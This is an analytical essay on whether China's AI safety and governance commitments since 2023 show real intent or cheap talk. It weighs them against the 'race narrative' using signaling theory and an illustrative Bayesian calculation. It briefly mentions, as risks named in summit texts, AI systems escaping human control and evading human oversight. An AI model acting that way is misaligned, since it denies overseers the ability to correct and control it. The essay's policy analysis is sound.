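# China's AI safety and governance commitments: evidence of intent or cheap talk?

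## What has China promised about AI, and what claim are the promises set against?

China's commitments on AI safety and governance are the declarations, agreements with the United States and new institutions through which the Chinese government has, since 2023, addressed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time; one deals with nuclear weapons. Some analysts cite these steps against the claim that China is racing recklessly to build the most powerful AI. Others see statements that cost Beijing nothing. The main steps are these:

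- November 2023: China, the United States, Britain, the EU and twenty-five other countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, by the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) count.
- 16 November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement).
- February 2025: leading Chinese AI experts launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
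- 26 July 2025: Premier Li Qiang announces the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) in Shanghai.
- May 2026: Xi and President Donald Trump agree in Beijing that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: during Xi's visit to Washington the two governments set up that dialogue and agree on a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

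The White House announced the September dialogue as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council, the cabinet, called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both texts. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and has no technical meaning here. In the debate about a race, superintelligence still has its older meaning of AI that far surpasses human ability.

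### The race narrative

The rival claim, known as the race narrative, is that China is racing the United States to build the most powerful AI and will not hold back, so the United States must not hold back either. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fear of losing this race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans soon began using the argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,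 a prominent critic of the narrative, and focuses on the commercial motives of the people who spread it, though those motives do not settle whether the narrative is right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strategic case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the passages that Transformer quotes, he expects the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. He also warns there that the free world might not survive the contest over AGI. He proposed building more computing and energy capacity than China, on a scale of a trillion dollars.

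Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, puts more weight on China's character as an opponent. He argues that China has "the will and the means" to remake the world, whereas the Soviet Union tried but never had the scientific, technological or economic means. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, from May 2026, focuses on China's conduct. It says Chinese developers have nearly closed the gap at the Party's behest, often by suspicious methods, and accuses Beijing of apparently orchestrating a campaign against American data centers. Senior officials have spoken in similar terms. The US treasury secretary told the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," a remark that The Economist repeats in *MAD problem* (2026).

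Taken together, these arguments contain four claims:

1. China's leaders aim to be first to AGI or superintelligence.
2. They would exploit any American restraint and accept none themselves.
3. They neglect AI safety.
4. Agreement with them is therefore worthless.

Aschenbrenner's essay depends mainly on claim 1, and the campaign against SB 1047 mainly on claim 2. Critics of claim 3 have stated it most crisply. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse sums up a logic that he says pervades American policy and technology circles as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" For claim 4, ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports that American hawks argue Chinese negotiators have every incentive to give up very little, because long talks preserve the status quo.

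The "therefore" in claim 4 is the weakest step in the argument. A government may want to win a race and still keep an agreement that protects it from disaster, as nuclear rivals have done. It may also sincerely worry about safety but break its word to gain an advantage. Claim 4 gets most of its support from claim 2 and hardly any from claim 1 alone.

Some people who fear a Chinese lead in AI don't accept the whole argument. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. But in September 2026 he was among the American AI leaders calling for slower development of frontier AI.

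The commitments are also more relevant to some of the four claims than to others. A declaration about AI risk is relevant to whether Chinese leaders neglect safety, but it reveals little about whether they want to reach AGI first. Evidence on that question comes mostly from plans and budgets. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services rather than to reach AGI. China specialists widely share his view, although the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI and several heads of Chinese companies have said they aim to build AGI.

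### Three readings of the commitments

The commitments can be read as evidence against the race narrative. Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that safety has become a political priority in China. He points to a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and to a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, conclude in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They cite CnAISDA and the Action Plan as meaningful steps on governance and find no sign of a state AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

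Tse's evidence is against claim 3 of the narrative, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's is chiefly against claim 1. Neither case refutes claim 2. Tse also cites Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, who told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. His remark gives a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to develop AI faster.

Sceptics see China's promises as cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make and break without consequence, or as a performance for foreign audiences. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Economist that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". *MAD problem* adds that the documents accompanying DeepSeek's v4 model, released in April 2026, omitted safeguards common in American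 laboratories. That fits Fedasiuk's view, but the article also suggests that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to pose the gravest dangers, or that their makers may lack the time and money to test them. ChinaTalk notes that both American and Chinese negotiators may want a result to announce at a summit or the image of a responsible power. If so, an empty agreement would not reflect on China alone.

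A third group of analysts accepts that the concern is real but doubts that it is about the pace of AI development. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, sets out this view in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). In her account, Americans debate safety versus speed, meaning how fast capabilities should grow relative to anyone's ability to test and secure them, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. Party leaders want rapid adoption of AI throughout the economy but fear it will weaken their command of information, data and social order.

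Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) draws the same contrast, as does *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column in which Catherine Thorbecke describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart.

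The essay shows the priorities expected of a security minister, but it cannot by itself establish how the whole leadership ranks its worries. It is consistent with the September summit, where Xi said that AI must stay under human control and neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. China's refusal of restraint is therefore little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real American offer of it.

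China may also sincerely want influence over global rules. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing treats AI governance as "a primary instrument of statecraft". They argue that Chinese products will already comply in countries that adopt Chinese-style standards, while American companies will have to build separate versions, leave the market or accept censorship. Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025. Fedasiuk regards the talk of safety as a performance and the pursuit of standards as entirely serious, and these views are compatible.

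### The word *anquan*

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually reserve "AI safety" for accidents, misuse and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), and use "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean any of these, and may also mean the security of Communist Party rule.

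The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so what China appears to have promised depends partly on the translator. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, called for a new system to oversee AI *anquan*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke translate this as an "AI security oversight system". An analyst interviewed for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, called it an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The analyst thought the passage was important because it appeared in a section on public safety, and because no document of that rank had previously referred directly to AI safety in that sense, as distinct from content control.

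Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, warns against taking such passages as a sign that Chinese and Western views are converging. He examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Western AI labs would recognize some of the 31 main risks they list, but the first are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability. Sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a potential threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards, so they knew that at least one official use of "safety" covers political risks.

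Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reads the trend differently. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advance. Colville credits him with the argument that the official term, *anquan*, has begun to include existential risks. Later documents partly support this argument. In its latest governance framework, the regulator recognises loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology as risks, as Lee notes. *Anquan* now covers more risks but keeps its political meaning, so a reader has to check which risks each commitment names.

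### Who speaks for China

The commitments come from parts of the Chinese state with different responsibilities. The table follows Lee's account, with the foreign ministry added.

| Institution | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Announces talks with other governments; in September 2026 dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and labels for synthetic media; supervises the standards body behind the national AI safety framework |
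| Ministry of Science and Technology | Helped issue trial rules for ethics review of research |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) | Carry out the "AI+" initiative, which aims to push adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles foreign espionage and domestic political security |
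| People's Liberation Army | Pursues "intelligentization", a formal defence objective since 2019 |

These groups overlap; for instance, the industry ministry joined the internet regulator in issuing the labelling rules. But Lee thinks the people working on frontier risk in the science ministry, universities and laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She also finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone is arguing for restraint.

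A commitment signed by one of these bodies therefore does not necessarily bind the others. The foreign ministry can promise a dialogue, but it does not approve models, set adoption targets or command missile forces. The choice of delegates can also determine what a meeting is about. At the first US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

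Statements by prominent individuals can also be mistaken for government policy. *MAD problem* recounts that in late April 2026 Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told an audience at the US Capitol that the world should regulate AI and perhaps slow it. Less than five months later the foreign ministry rejected the American calls to slow down, so the scholars' remarks, even if sincere, were not a reliable guide to government policy.

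A diplomatic promise binds Chinese AI companies only if a regulator turns it into a rule. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial competitors and says neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before the company became famous in January 2025. He grants that the state can still direct such companies when it sees a critical national interest.

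China's ministries and army all answer to the same Party leadership, so a promise that Xi makes in person, as at Lima or at the 2026 summits, could in principle bind them all, which no ministry's signature could do. Outsiders cannot easily see whether orders follow. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet in China's public discussion of AI to "control, not consent", so a ministry's or laboratory's silence is poor evidence that it agrees with the leadership's promises.

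## When does a promise show what a government intends?

A promise reveals a government's intentions only if a government with other intentions would be less likely to make it. If China would have signed a declaration on AI risk whether or not it was racing to build advanced AI, its signature isn't evidence either way. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, beginning with statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker.

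### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk can be true and useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) begins with the example of a company that must give a worker, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing how able she is. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only when she is able, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

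Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. They also ask whether a promise about future conduct is self-committing, meaning that the speaker has an incentive to keep it once the listener believes it.

Rival governments usually share some interests and not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this middle case and found that the better-informed side truthfully reveals only the range in which its information lies. Farrell and Rabin explain why with an example in which Sally's true ability is *t*, but she wants a company to believe it is *t + b*. She would always exaggerate an exact figure, so the company can't trust one. If she can only choose between "low", "middling" and "high", however, she tells the truth, because claiming the next category up may get her a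 job she can't do. As *b* grows and the two sides' interests diverge further, credible talk becomes vaguer until it conveys nothing.

The United States and China would both suffer if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, so a Chinese statement that this danger exists can be sincere and informative. Their interests diverge over who builds the most powerful systems first, so a statement about the pace of development deserves less trust. The model also suggests that vague declarations can be innocent, since two rivals may not be able to tell each other anything more precise and be believed.

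Governments have sometimes changed course because of words alone. In 1876 Tsar Alexander II hoped Germany would guarantee its neutrality if Russia went to war with Austria. Bismarck refused and warned that Germany would not let Russia deal Austria a death-blow. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* cites a Russian diplomat's account that Russia dropped the idea of war because of this warning. Dismissing cheap talk can also be dangerous. In October 1950 China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials discounted the warning, partly because China had not backed it with any act that involved sacrifice or risk, and Chinese troops attacked within weeks.

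### Aumann's objection

Both of those cases were threats. Promises of restraint face a further difficulty, which the game theorist Robert Aumann described in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with two hunters, who each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If one hunts stag and the other hunts rabbits, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

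If a hunter expects the other to hunt stag, hunting stag too gives a payoff of 9, while catching rabbits gives 8. The promise "I will hunt stag" is therefore self-committing, meaning that a hunter who expects to be believed has a reason to keep it. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of hunter will make the same promise, so the other hunter can't tell from it which kind made it.

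The same reasoning applies to AI if hunting stag stands for holding back and hunting rabbits for racing. A state that plans to race gains if its rival slows down, so it will promise restraint just as a state that plans to hold back would. The stag hunt is an optimistic model, because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. The race narrative's claim that China would exploit any American restraint describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that game, a promise of restraint is not self-committing, because a state would gain by breaking it even if its rival held back.

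Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested whether it would with 160 volunteers in Manchester, who played two games for a few pounds. One was a stag hunt. In the other, a player who planned the safe move would earn the same whatever the opponent did, and so had no motive to mislead. Letting players announce their intentions first raised how often pairs reached the best joint outcome from 2% to 70% in the game without that motive, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the stag hunt. Players who announced cooperation then cooperated 87% of the time in the game without a motive to mislead, and 45% of the time in the stag hunt.

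Those results support Aumann's objection, although talk still helped a little in the stag hunt. Cheap talk fared better in later experiments. When only one player sent a message, and did so before choosing a move, more than 90% of those who promised cooperation kept their word. Aumann's objection is therefore a reason to give a promise of restraint little weight, but it doesn't prove that the promise is false.

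### What makes a signal costly

Observers learn more from an act that a racing state would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose that the act costs a racing state C<sub>R</sub> and a non-racing state C<sub>N</sub>, and that being believed is worth B<sub>R</sub> and B<sub>N</sub> to them. The act separates the two kinds of state when:

C<sub>R</sub> > B<sub>R</sub> and C<sub>N</sub> < B<sub>N</sub>

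An act shows what a government intends if a state racing to develop AI would lose more by it than it would gain from being believed, while a non-racing state would still find it worthwhile. The difference between the two states' losses matters more than the size of either loss. A billion-dollar AI testing laboratory is expensive, but it may be equally useful to both. Inspectors with the power to stop large training runs would keep a racing state from its main goal, while a non-racing state would lose mostly secrecy, though that may be a serious loss too.

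*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make signals costly. They can sink costs, by accepting a loss at the outset that they bear whatever happens later, or tie their hands, by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they break their word. Mobilizing troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but it also ties hands, because a leader who mobilizes and then backs down looks weak.

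Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that sunk costs are a poor way to make promises about powerful AI credible. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival, but their reasoning applies equally to a Chinese promise. In their model, a state that fails to reassure its rival faces a preventive attack. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding that attack, because it gets the chance to dominate afterwards. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept. In the notation above, B<sub>R</sub> is larger than B<sub>N</sub>, which makes a separating act harder to find.

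Tied hands can do better by restraining the aggressive state, even when they don't reveal its intentions. If dominance is worth V to that state and it would lose m by breaking the promise, it will keep the promise only when m is at least as large as V. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it, so the promise doesn't show which kind a state is. It would distinguish them only if the aggressive state preferred immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, and m exceeded V by at least the losses from that war.

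This result separates the question of what China wants from the question of whether an agreement would restrain it, which the debate about China often merges. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between a signal, which conveys what a state already wants, and a commitment, which changes what it will find worthwhile later. An agreement with a strong penalty could restrain China even if it had wanted to race all along.

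Patell and Guest's model assumes an enormous prize, and they stress that AI may never deliver one. If the prize is smaller or less certain, ordinary penalties do more to deter a government from breaking its promises. Two of their other worries would remain. A state that becomes much more powerful may stop caring about consequences that once deterred it. A government's aims may also change with its leaders or opportunities, so a sincere promise from 2023 is weaker evidence about the government of 2030 than about the one that made it.

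Governments also reveal things without meaning to. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarizes a distinction that Jervis, a political scientist, drew in 1970 between signals and indices. Signals are what an actor chooses to convey, often "on the cheap". Indices are behaviour that is hard to fake, either because faking it would demand too much or because the behaviour is too much part of what the actor is. China's spending on chips and data centers is closer to an index than any communiqué is. But it indicates capability more clearly than purpose, since the same data center can train a frontier model or run software for factories.

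Even a well-designed signal works only if its audience pays attention to it. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries, sets out the standard view that observers should ignore acts that benign and malign states could perform equally easily. Her own research suggests that political leaders often overlook costly signals and rely instead on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on an adversary's weapons. A warm summit can therefore persuade a president more than its content warrants.

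### Can an autocracy tie its hands?

The penalty in Fearon's account comes mainly from audience costs, meaning the punishment that a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Scholars long assumed that democracies had an advantage here, because voters can remove a leader. Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argues that audience costs depend on three things:

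- whether domestic groups can and will coordinate to punish the leader;
- whether those groups disapprove of backing down;
- whether foreigners can see that punishment is possible.

Senior officials in an autocracy can sometimes meet all three conditions. Weeks's analysis of military disputes supported her view that democracies are no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs. It is less clear whether today's China meets the conditions. Senior Party members could in principle discipline a leader, but Xi has accumulated personal power, and the abolition of presidential term limits in 2018 removed one formal check. Outsiders also see little of what happens inside the leadership, which makes the third condition harder to meet even if the Party would punish a broken promise.

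Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies China, identified nationalist street protest as a more visible mechanism. The government allowed demonstrations after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Protests are risky to suppress once they have begun and can turn against the authorities, so allowing them makes it harder for leaders to give way. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the government prevented protests, which left it free to compromise. Stopping protests can also reassure a foreign government, because Chinese leaders accept nationalist anger at home to do it.

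Neither account transfers easily to a promise of restraint in AI. Nationalists may punish a leader for yielding to Washington, but they have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to Washington and gets ahead. Patell and Guest have the same doubt about American voters, so the problem isn't unique to autocracies, though they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs can make assurances credible. Party officials might also object if a broken promise endangered the Party itself, for instance by making an AI system harder to control.

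Foreign governments are more likely to punish a broken promise. They could withdraw cooperation or stop treating China as a responsible power, and Beijing values that reputation. But they would have to notice the breach and care enough to respond.

### Four kinds of cost, applied to AI

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two distinctions allow four combinations. He added installment costs, which a state will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can partly recover by keeping its word. A foreign nuclear base involves both sunk and installment costs, since a country has to build it and then maintain it. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that threatens war, because they save lives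 if it does fight.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies this typology to AI. It was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and its case studies cover military AI, American efforts to promote "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. The table gives the paper's examples, and the final column describes how a racing state might respond.

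| Kind of cost | When the state pays | AI examples from CSET | How a racing state could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Break the promise if nobody can detect or punish the breach |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Licensing of algorithms, large investments in testing facilities | Pay, and use the facilities to improve its own models |
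| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification, tools to account for chips in data centers | Cooperate until the advantage of leaving is large enough |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some recovery later | More interpretable models, work on standards | Recover the cost through better products and influence over the rules |

CSET's typology helps sort commitments, but an act's inclusion in the table doesn't make it evidence of whether a government intends to race. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. Policy statements and votes can fit that definition, but only if some audience will punish the sender for backing down. Signing a declaration could therefore be a costly signal from a government with a watchful parliament and cheap talk from one without.

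CSET also warns that private companies lead much of the work on AI and may have different interests from their governments. A Chinese company that releases its model for anyone to download may alarm or reassure Washington even if the Chinese government did not intend to signal anything. Openness also conflicts with security, even for honest governments, because a government that proves what its systems can do may help rivals copy or attack them.

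In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. But the experiments measured what people believe, and a state racing to develop AI could exploit the same tendency by choosing gestures that look like sacrifices but give up little.

### An illustrative calculation

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change their belief that China is racing. They multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if China is racing divided by its probability if China is not. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. In every row the observer starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

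| What China does | Probability if racing | Probability if not racing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that China is racing, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a declaration | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Refuses to sign | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Accepts outside inspection | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Refuses inspection | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 64% |

Signing barely changes the observer's estimate, because almost any government would sign. Accepting inspection changes it a lot, because a racing state would rarely accept. In the inspection row, the odds that the state is racing fall from 1 to 0.2, which is a probability of about 17% (0.2 divided by 1.2).

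Signing gains a government almost no trust, but refusing to sign arouses real suspicion, so a government has good reason to sign whatever its plans. Refusing inspection raises suspicion less than one might expect, because half of the non-racing states in this example also refuse. They may fear espionage or doubt that the other side would accept the same terms.

The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who starts at 80% ends at 79% after the signature and at 44% after inspection. Two people can therefore agree on how much an act reveals and still disagree about what China intends.

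Observers often make the mistake of adding up many small signals as if each were separate evidence. If ten signatures each have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, multiplying the ratios lowers the chance that China is racing from 50% to about 37%. But this is valid only if the signatures are independent of one another, given whether China is racing. Suppose they all come from one motive, such as a wish to look responsible abroad. A government that signs the first declaration for that reason will sign the other nine whether or not it is racing. Each later signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at the 49% reached after the first.

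Real cases usually fall between these extremes. A new commitment adds evidence of intent to the extent that a state racing to develop AI would have been reluctant to make it, even after making the earlier ones. A tenth declaration in familiar language rarely adds much evidence, but a first agreement to let foreigners inspect a data center might.

### Five tests for a commitment

The theory suggests five questions to ask of each Chinese commitment:

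1. *Cost.* Would the act cost a racing state more than it gains from being believed? Money spent on something that also helps a state to race counts for little.
2. *Precision.* Could anyone name an act that would break the promise? Vague language can be sincere, as Crawford and Sobel's model shows, but a government can hardly be caught breaking it.
3. *Observability.* Could outsiders detect a breach? Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to check both that known AI systems have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. It is much easier to see whether a government has held a meeting or published a rule.
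4. *Follow-through.* Did orders, laws, budgets or changes in conduct follow, and did they last once they became inconvenient? Steps that the government had already planned before the promise are weak evidence that it changed anything.
5. *Rival explanations.* Would China have acted in the same way to gain influence over global rules, tighten political control at home or win relief from export controls? A motive that a racing state would share pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, even when the motive is sincere.

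## What do the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan oblige China to do?

Neither document legally binds China, sets a deadline or provides a way to check what China does. The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement that governments agreed at a British summit, so it shows what China would accept from another government. China wrote the Action Plan itself and published it at its own conference, so the proposals in it show what China asks for.

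### What the Bletchley signatories promised

The declaration's warnings about AI are stronger than its commitments to address the dangers. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accept that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do something other than what people wanted.

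The promises are in four sentences that use the verb "resolve". The signatories resolve to:

- work together, through existing international forums, towards AI that is safe and "human-centric";
- intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, in order to identify them, understand them and "as appropriate act";
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety;
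- keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research.

The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times. The signatories set an agenda of national policies, including better tests for AI models and more openness from the companies that build them, but they recognize that their approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They only "encourage" developers to explain how they will measure and control dangerous capabilities. The only date given for future action is 2024, when the signatories hope to meet again.

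It is hard to name anything China could do that would clearly break these promises. A Chinese company could train a model of any size, skip every safety test and release it for anyone to download, and the Chinese government would still be in compliance. China would probably be in breach if it withdrew from all international discussion of AI. The United States and the other signatories have the same freedom, so the vagueness is not evidence about China in particular.

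On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed how to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a more practical document than the Declaration, lists ten countries, the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not China or any Chinese company. Britain chose whom to convene, so China's absence does not amount to a refusal. China's signature at Bletchley therefore covers a description of the risks and a promise to keep talking, but no arrangement for testing.

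### What attending cost China and what it gained

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at the Bletchley summit and shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. China's invitation had been controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, criticized her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China, arguing that Beijing treats AI as an instrument of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers (Henshall 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

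On 17 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. China could have protested by staying away from the summit, which a close American ally was hosting. Its attendance is modest evidence that it wanted to be part of the discussion even when relations with the United States were bad.

China gave up little by attending, however, and it gained a platform. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers, and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip restrictions.

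Drexel also suggested two ways a government trying to win the AI race could benefit from appearing concerned about safety. Taking part in safety discussions might give China time to work on its own AI. And if Chinese leaders believed that the chip restrictions had left China unable to catch up with American systems, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the United States down. A state that is behind has a motive to recommend restraint whatever it believes about the danger, which is the problem Aumann identified with promises to hunt stag.

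There was also some evidence of real concern. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined foreign colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought the Chinese authorities might have cleared the paper in advance, since they do not usually welcome petitions. If so, officials may have shared the concern or seen an advantage in appearing to share it.

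Henshall also quotes a disagreement about what could follow. Robert Trager, whose work on cheap talk is discussed above, pointed out that Washington and Moscow agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while they were bitter rivals. Drexel answered that American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate change and space debris separate from the wider rivalry, but had found that China kept subordinating them to it. The main question is whether China will treat AI safety as a separate matter, which cannot be determined from a signature at one summit on terms this loose.

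### China and the United States at the later summits

Three more summits have followed Bletchley, and the two governments' records at them are more alike than the debate suggests.

| Summit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended, but did not sign the ministers' statement | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
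| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China did not sign the ministerial statement at Seoul, which was the most specific of the four on extreme risks. In it, ministers planned to work on thresholds beyond which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. Examples of such capabilities included helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The Paris text dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the New Delhi declaration consisted largely of voluntary initiatives.

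China signed the broad texts but not the one that came closest to setting limits. A sceptic would expect that pattern, but it rests on a single abstention. China may have objected to the thresholds, or to joining a process in which the United States and its allies had done most of the drafting. At least one Chinese company did sign a separate set of company pledges at Seoul.

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit as Xi's special envoy. He far outranked the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. The official delegation nevertheless kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended side events there. A group of Chinese institutions also presented CnAISDA in Paris. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Some Chinese attendees had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed about AI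 safety, and were shocked when Vice-President J.D. Vance attacked European regulation.

The United States and China have each signed three of the four summit texts. China declined to sign at Seoul and the United States declined at Paris, so if refusing to sign were good evidence of recklessness, it would count equally against both. The American refusal also followed a change of president, which shows that such signatures bind the next government very weakly.

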